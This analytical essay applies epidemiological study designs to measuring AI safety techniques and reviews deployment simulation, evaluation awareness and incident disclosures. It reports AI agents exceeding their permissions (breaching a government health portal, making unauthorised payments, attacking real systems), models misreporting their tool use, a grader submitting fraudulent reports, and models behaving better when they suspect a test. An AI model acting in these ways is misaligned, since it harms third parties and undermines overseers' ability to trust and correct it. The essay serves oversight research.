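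The design assumes that the vaccine does not affect the other illnesses that cause the same symptoms. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* adds that the result applies to people who stay at home only if the vaccine works equally well in them. *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* warns that researchers must re-examine such assumptions for every new use, and notes that nobody did so for COVID-19 vaccines until the design was already widespread.

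The result is the protective effect *P* as a proportion of *H*₀, the harm without the intervention, so it does not show how many cases the vaccine prevents.

A similar study of an AI system seems possible. Suppose a chatbot's filter is on for some customers and off for others, and users report 1,000 bad answers. Reviewers find dangerous advice in 200 of them and unrelated faults, such as wrong dates, in the other 800. The filter was on for 40 of the 200 dangerous answers and 400 of the 800 others. The odds ratio is (40/160) ÷ (400/400), or 0.25, so the filter appears to prevent 75% of dangerous advice.

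But a filter can also cause complaints. If blocking harmless requests led to 200 more reports, the odds among the unrelated faults would be 600/400, and the filter's apparent effectiveness would rise to 83% although it had prevented no additional harm. The design also fails for harm that the user wants, because someone who gets help with a weapon will not report it.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

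Spironolactone was a cheap, long-familiar drug when the RALES trial tested it in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*, reported that 35% of the patients taking it died, compared with 46% of those on a placebo, a 30% lower risk of death. The main danger was hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can stop the heart. ACE inhibitors, which these patients also took, make it more likely. Yet serious cases were rare in the trial, occurring in 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*.

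An interrupted time series can show what happens when doctors act on such a result. Researchers fit a trend to the period before a dated change, extend it, and compare it with what followed. A common version is

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D*

where *Y* is the outcome at time *t*, the change happens at *t*₀, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The old trend is *a* + *bt*, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is any change in slope. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time.

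Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, analysed prescriptions and hospital records for 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. These are their figures for patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
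| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions rose immediately after the trial's publication. In 2001 there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia than expected from earlier years (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

Wider use alone can't explain this. Prescriptions rose by 115 per 1,000 patients. At the rates seen in RALES, 115 more users would have had about one extra serious case, but admissions rose by almost nine. Patients in routine care were probably less suited to the drug than those in the trial. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which 31% of patients given spironolactone did not meet the trial's criteria, because their kidney function was too poor or their potassium was already too high.

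Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths overall or in readmissions for heart failure, but the drug could still have helped the patients who took it. If spironolactone cut deaths by 30% among the 115 extra users and did nothing for everyone else, total deaths would fall by only 3–4%, which would be hard to detect.

The same trial had different effects in Tayside, a region of Scotland. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found that use of the drug among similar patients rose from 20 to 70 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001, far above Ontario's level. But severe hyperkalaemia in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients, and hospital admissions for it stayed very rare. Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring, since the number of potassium tests doubled. Their figures imply that tests per prescription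 fell slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6, so Tayside's doctors seem to have kept up an existing habit of testing rather than become more careful. The study did not measure monitoring in Ontario, so careful monitoring is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference between the two regions.

A company that switched on an AI filter for all its users on one date could use stored records to run an interrupted time series analysis. It would need to check that it had not also changed the model that week, and that a news story had not brought in many curious users.

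### Switching a filter on in stages

In a stepped rollout, groups receive an intervention one after another, in random order, until everyone has it. At each stage researchers can compare the groups that have it with those still waiting, so a change that affects all the groups at once biases the estimate less.

In an invented example, a company gives a new filter to customer group A in week 2 and to group B in week 3. The table shows harmful answers per 100,000 conversations.

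| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (filter from week 2) | 20 | 15 |
| B (no filter yet) | 24 | 36 |

The filter probably prevented about half of the harm in group A. Group A's rate fell from 20 to 15, while group B's rose by half in the same week. With the same rise and no filter, group A's rate would have reached 30. A before-and-after comparison would leave out that rise and put the reduction at only 25%. The estimate of one half assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend and that users did not move between them, as attackers might.

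Of these designs, the stepped rollout suits an AI developer best, because software companies often release features gradually and can easily randomize the order. This design works only for new techniques, since few companies would remove an existing safeguard to measure its effect. An interrupted time series takes less work but is more likely to mislead, and a test-negative study may suit outside researchers who can collect users' complaints. All of these methods give results only after the public has started using the system.

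### Replaying conversations before release

Deployment simulation tries to produce the answer earlier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays past user conversations through an unreleased model:

1. They choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
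2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions labels each reply, and the share in each category becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, to check the forecast.

For instance, if a user asked GPT-5.2 four questions, GPT-5.4 might receive the first three with GPT-5.2's answers and then answer the fourth itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

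The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before answering. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The results therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic and may underrepresent people with something to hide.

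The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as hate, help with self-harm, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

The test of GPT-5.4 was the most rigorous because Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before seeing any production results. However, they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so the final forecasts were not true pre-release forecasts. The analyses of GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective.

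### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and challenging prompts predicted whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and challenging prompts 54%. Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

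Simulation's 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and the challenging prompts' 54% is 7 out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation gets 9 of 10 predictions right and the challenging prompts get 7. With smaller changes included, the counts are 20 and 16 out of 27. Simulation does better in both recounts, but by a smaller margin.

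The forecast rates for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. This selection shows incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
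| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that could not have been predicted from the older model's rate. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

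A forecast that nothing would change did about as well overall. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The score was the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real counts are if the forecast is right:

score = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of incidents in *N* conversations. Common behaviours affect this score most. Simulation forecast fabricated facts poorly, and without that category it would have had the better average.

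Simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This pattern has limited use because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

Simulation also estimated rates better than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the results, so they do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably reflects large, stable differences between categories, since in every model inventing facts is dozens of times more common than praising extremists.

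### Errors from the software and errors from the sample

Simulation can go wrong because the replay software differs from the product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. Let *r*(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, *r*(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and *r*(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

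*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The left side is the full forecast error. The ratio in the first bracket reflects the change of conversations, because both rates come from the same replay software. The ratio in the last bracket reflects the software, because both rates come from GPT-5.4's own conversations. The errors multiply, like the steps of an effectiveness cascade, and can cancel out if one is too high and the other too low.

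The software caused most of the largest errors. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the software must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay generated answers differently from the live product, a difference they have since fixed. As in the experiments on scaffolds, the same model behaved differently in different software.

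They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. The same variation could easily hide a filter's effect in an interrupted time series on ChatGPT.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

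Replaying an AI agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may edit files or send messages. Testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent, Codex.

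To measure realism, they showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulating model had no extra help, its continuation passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when it had the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Passing this test is only indirect evidence that the simulation produces the right rates of misbehaviour, although rates for GPT-5.4 in its own replayed tasks were similar to the real ones.

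Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's researchers used to test their filters. The conversations date from 2023–2024 and involve much older models. Forecasts from WildChat got the direction of change right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

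An outsider would usually also lack access to the model's private reasoning, which the graders read when looking for dishonesty. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. An outsider using public data could therefore detect a large problem but would probably miss a modest one. Nobody has yet tested whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models.

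### Failure rates in tests and in production

Because the paper publishes production rates, readers can compare them with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had already acknowledged in 2025 that its difficult tests for sensitive conversations do not represent average traffic. Self-harm shows how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Challenging prompts about self-harm answered unsafely | Unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in production |
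|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by three-quarters on the test but by only a third in production. A company that reported only the test result would have overstated the improvement for its users.

No single factor converts test failure rates into production rates. GPT-5.4's failure rate on challenging prompts was about 350 times its production rate for self-harm, 60 times for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence. Even though it failed none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, it still gave help with such crime in 11.4 of every 100,000 production replies.

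The production figures also have a weakness, because they measure failures as a share of all replies, whatever the subject. If fewer people mentioned self-harm one month, the rate would fall even if the model had not changed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safeguards weakened as a conversation grew, but the figures combine short and long conversations, so they cannot show whether this still happens.

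### Replaying conversations with a technique on and off

All of these rates measure *H*₁, the harm from a whole model with its safeguards in place, and the study has no matching *H*₀. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 does not isolate the effect of any one technique either, because the two models differ in training, abilities and much else.

The same method could presumably estimate a safety technique's protective effect if the developer replayed each conversation once with the technique and once without it, leaving every other safeguard unchanged. Graders would then label both answers without knowing which was which. To test a filter, the developer could run stored answers through it. Testing safety training would require a version of the model without that training, and the developer would not show that version's answers to users.

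Suppose a company tests a hidden safety instruction, which it adds to every conversation, by replaying one million conversations with and without it. Suppose also that 45 conversations produce a harmful answer only without the instruction, 5 only with it, and 15 in both cases. Then *H*₀ is 60 per million, *H*₁ is 20, and *P* is 40. The standard error is about √(45 + 5), or 7, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 26 to 54. The five answers that were harmful only with the instruction may be due to chance, but reviewers should read them in case the instruction caused them.

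The company should report both *P* and the percentage of harm prevented, here 67%, because some errors distort only one of them. If the replay software halves both harm rates, *P* drops from 40 to 20 but the percentage stays the same. The percentage drops to 40%, with *P* still at 40, if the graders wrongly label 40 harmless answers per million as harmful in both conditions. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* deals with the equivalent problem of imperfect diagnostic tests.

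After release, the company could check one of the two harm rates behind the estimate. If the rate with the instruction in the replay matches the rate in production, the replay's rate without the instruction becomes more believable, though still unproven. The company could also compare the percentage of harmful answers prevented in the replay with the same figure from a laboratory test. If the instruction prevented 95% of harmful answers to difficult prompts in the laboratory and 67% in the replay, the drop would be evidence of an efficacy–effectiveness gap.

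A replay also has a biased sample, because the stored conversations come from people who were already using the protected system. Someone whose second request was refused may have left, so the sample may lack the later requests they would have sent to an unprotected model. As in a shadow deployment, attackers can't respond to the safeguard being tested. Both users and attackers can respond during a stepped rollout, so a developer could run a replay before release and then use the rollout to check its results.

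### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replay over written tests is that fewer details reveal it to be a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by having GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own earlier work and judge whether each was a test. The model labelled 98.9–100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

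This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of runs from tests of scheming and cheating. For the simulated conversations, this rate and the other measures of awareness were all within 2.6 times the figures for real conversations.

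Newer models recognise tests more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

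A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS. Searching a model's stated reasoning can therefore miss most cases in which it recognises a test.

Awareness distorts a result only if the model acts on it. Let *a* be the share of cases that a model takes for tests, *h*(*T*) its rate of harmful answers in those cases, and *h*(*R*) its rate in the rest. Then

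measured harm = *a* × *h*(*T*) + (1 − *a*) × *h*(*R*)

Suppose a model answers 1% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs and 5% of real conversations, it will answer 1.4% of dangerous requests in the evaluation and 9.6% in use. If it answered dangerous requests at the same rate whether or not it suspected a test, even recognizing every test would make no difference.

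Developers report evaluation awareness more often than its effect on behavior. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's investigators linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A company could estimate this by removing the clues that a test is a test, or by replaying the same request in an ordinary conversation and in an obvious exam.

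People also behave differently when observed, as patients in the malaria adherence studies may have done when they expected a follow-up visit. Medical researchers call this the Hawthorne effect and can often avoid it by using routine records, much as a replay uses ordinary conversations. But observation mostly changes whether a patient takes a pill, not what the pill does in the body. Safety training protects only through the model's behaviour, so if a model behaves well only under test conditions, its training gives no protection in routine use.

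Models can also mistake real situations for tests. At the rates Williams and colleagues found, if 1% of a model's conversations were tests, only about one in six of the conversations it labelled as tests would be one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI evaluation. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that this would harm real people, so mistaking targets for simulations can't be the whole explanation.

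### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A realistic replay can still miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

A test of one million conversations that finds no failures rules out only failure rates above about three per million. A company with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. If the grader recognises only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about six per million.

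Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance (1 − *e*^(−0.1)) of producing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to replay 30 million. The same hypothetical company would see the failure about ten times on its first day.

Discovering an unfamiliar failure takes more data than counting a known one, because auditors have to notice a pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that auditors would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds more common than 2.86 per 100,000, almost seven times the limit given by 3/*n*. The audit found no new kinds. The method's one demonstrated success is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1,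 which it would have revealed before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

Developers can improve their odds of finding rare failures by sampling riskier conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling when they estimate the overall failure rate. If all the one-in-10-million failures fell within an identifiable 1% of conversations, a million replays from that 1% would contain about ten of them. But developers have to know which conversations are riskier, and old conversations may not include the risky kind. For example, a model newly able to operate a bank account may fail in ways that no earlier conversation could trigger.

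## Incident reports and reviews of practice

Clinical trials, like replays, are often too small to reveal rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports of suspected harm after they approve a drug. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report suspected harms voluntarily, while manufacturers must by law report those they learn of.

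### How reports exposed cerivastatin

Reviewers look for reactions that turn up unusually often with one drug. A common measure is

reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If liver failure appears in 5% of reports about one drug and 1% of reports about all others, the ratio is 5, and reviewers read the individual cases. They can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. But a high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because a drug can also have a high ratio if it causes few other complaints.

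Cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, shows how much such reports can achieve. Statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure. When the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, the American regulator, the FDA, had received reports of 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis in patients taking it. Twelve of those patients had also been taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. In *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis*, Staffa, Chang and Green (2002) divided each statin's reported deaths by its number of prescriptions. They found 3.16 deaths per million prescriptions for cerivastatin and no more than 0.19 for any other statin.

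The 3.16 is not the risk of dying, because

reports = people exposed × true rate × share of cases that someone reports

and the last share is usually unknown. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Deaths are probably reported more often than rashes, and publicity brings in more reports of everything. Most reporting schemes also have no count of the people exposed. The FDA's analysts had to get prescription numbers from another source.

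The comparison between statins was still persuasive, because reporting bias could explain the difference only if doctors had reported cerivastatin deaths about 17 times as readily as deaths on the next-worst statin. The voluntary reports had revealed the danger but couldn't measure it, because they didn't show how many patients took each drug. Graham and colleagues (2004) later measured it using health-insurance records that identified everyone who took the drugs. Hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis were about 12 times as common with cerivastatin alone as with three other statins.

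### AI companies' disclosures in 2026

AI companies have started to publish similar reports. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misalignment, in which a model disobeys instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company.

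By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions. In one, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI labelled critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission.

Cases like these are useful even when we don't know how often they happen. Few people writing a safety test would have thought to check whether a model would pay with a stranger's money, just as few doctors running a trial of a sedative would have thought to examine newborns' arms. OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation and monitoring all of that activity for misalignment. One well-described case can justify a precaution like that, but it can't show whether the precaution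 works.

For AI disclosures, the equation for drug reports needs one more term:

published cases = runs × true rate × share detected × share disclosed

A run here is one attempt by a model at a task. If the number of published cases rises, a change in any of the four terms could be the cause.

### Eighty-three days to an email

Incidents take time to detect and disclose, and the best-documented example is the breach of an Australian government website. An OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

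| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| Record until OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first two stages are uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long.

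American drug manufacturers must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The total delay would still have been up to 69 days, because most of it came before anyone had recorded the breach. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives the company a reason to monitor less closely. To shorten the time before a breach is recorded, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

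Governments have so far concentrated on reporting. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) describes possible rules that would require AI companies to report security breaches by their products. The Australian government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's incidents.

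Delays in finding and publishing cases also distort any trend. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but this may not mean that OpenAI's agents have behaved better since, because more cases from the summer may still be undiscovered. All four cases added in mid-October dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. The most recent case, from 6 October, became public within ten days, so detection may now be faster. If it is, the number of published cases could rise over the next few months even if misbehaviour becomes rarer.

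### Which cases become public

Several people and programs filter the cases before publication, starting with automated graders. In the hospital-data case, the AI model that graded the research task did not consistently flag the unauthorised access, and in the case from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Under-reporting in medicine comes mostly from busy or doubtful doctors. Drugs play no part in reporting their own harms, whereas AI companies depend partly on AI models to find misbehaviour by other AI models.

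Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples of Claude's behaviour on real websites, some of them run by American federal, state or local agencies. It sorts the examples into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. Anthropic notified each agency, but withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the missing information outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", or tell how many similar cases each example represents.

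The setting of these incidents matters most to anyone asking whether safety techniques protect the public. OpenAI's six September cases arose in training or evaluation, and Anthropic's came from evaluations and internal use. Almost none of the disclosed incidents involved paying customers. Product safeguards may be preventing such incidents, or companies may search their own records more thoroughly than their customers' records. The disclosures are consistent with either explanation.

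The OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach and the Claude models in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also ran without the usual safeguards of customers' models. The article describes four incidents in which a model attacked or interfered with real systems because a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet by mistake. Incidents like these are evidence about *H*₀, the harm without a technique. They show that the tests' isolation failed, but they can't count as failures of filters that weren't running.

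Anthropic concluded in September that the misaligned behaviour in those incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and the milder behaviour in the October report doesn't contradict it. But the conclusion is about how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and we can't estimate that from a list of incidents in tests.

### Finding a denominator

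The companies did give the total number of records reviewed for two of their searches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. Four incidents in 481 million is fewer than one per 100 million. But in July, Anthropic had reviewed a much smaller set of about 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If all four incidents belonged to that set, the rate would be about three per 100,000, more than 3,000 times as high.

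The relevant risk is how often a model attacked a real system when it had been told to attack a simulated target and had a working internet connection. Neither figure measures this, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything. There may have been few runs under those conditions, in which case attacks on real systems were common among them. The production failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured for ChatGPT are easier to interpret because the number and kind of replies are known.

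Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases a search has missed by running a second, independent search of the same records:

estimated total = (cases in search 1 × cases in search 2) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose a company's monitor finds 15 incidents in a month of logs, outside auditors find 12, and 9 are on both lists. The estimated total is 15 × 12 ÷ 9 = 20. Together the two searches found 18, so both missed about two. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both to find, which is likely when a model hides what it did.

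With one extra fact about each incident, the reports could even yield an estimate of effectiveness. Vaccine researchers use a quick "screening method" that compares the share of patients who were vaccinated with the share of the population that was. The equivalent for an AI safeguard, which nobody seems to have tried, would be

effectiveness = 1 − (incidents with the safeguard ÷ incidents without it) × (work without it ÷ work with it)

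Suppose a safeguard covers 90% of agents' work, and 12 of 20 incidents happened where it was running. Its estimated effectiveness is 1 − (12/8) × (10/90), or 83%. A list of the incidents alone would make the safeguard look poor, since most happened despite it. The method assumes that protected and unprotected work are equally risky and that incidents are equally easy to detect in both. A monitor breaks the second assumption because it also finds incidents. If half of the incidents in unmonitored work went unnoticed, the true number there would be 16 rather than 8, and the monitor's true effectiveness would be 92%.

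### What OpenAI has promised to investigate

Whether incident reports contain such facts depends on what investigators have to record. The incident section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection and triage, investigation, mitigation and response, and external reporting. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, an employee or a user can flag an incident, and a response team then assesses its root cause, scope and impact and tries to contain it. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year.

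OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It sets out guidelines in three parts, one of which is investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and says that its guidelines are early and that it expects them to change.

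Investigators of a single incident are right to ask about its root cause, scope and impact. To learn about a safety technique, they would also have to record which techniques were meant to be running, whether they were, and in which versions. Otherwise they can't tell intervention failure from implementation failure. They should also record when the incident happened, when someone found it, when the affected people heard about it, and how much similar work was done in the same period. An AI company already has most of this in its logs, so it would be much easier to collect than the same details about a patient.

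### Counts of evaluated safeguards

Several reviews have counted how often anyone checks that a safeguard works, and they suggest that such checks are uncommon.

The most detailed count comes from vibe coding, in which programmers describe what they want in ordinary language, let an AI model write the software and often don't read the code line by line. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources, of which 190 were not peer reviewed, such as blogs, industry reports and videos. They define a safeguard as a technical or process control applied to the generated code, such as automated tests or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running the code).

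| What the source did with the safeguard | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only recommended it | 149 | 55% |
| Described it in use | 85 | 31% |
| Tested it | 38 | 14% |
| Total | 272 | 100% |

So for every safeguard that a source tested, about four were only recommended. These figures describe what gets published, which may differ from what programmers do, because blogs are full of advice and a team that tests its safeguards may never write about it. Sorting the sources also took some judgement, and when the second author repeated parts of the work, agreement was low in several checks until the two had discussed their differences. Many of these safeguards guard against ordinary bugs, so the 14% can't be applied to filters or monitors for dangerous requests. But the review's call for future work to evaluate safeguards would apply equally well to those techniques.

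Medical AI has stricter regulation but apparently little follow-up. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The share actually monitored may differ, since some hospitals may monitor tools without a plan from the maker and some makers may not carry out the plans they filed. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that an average score can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

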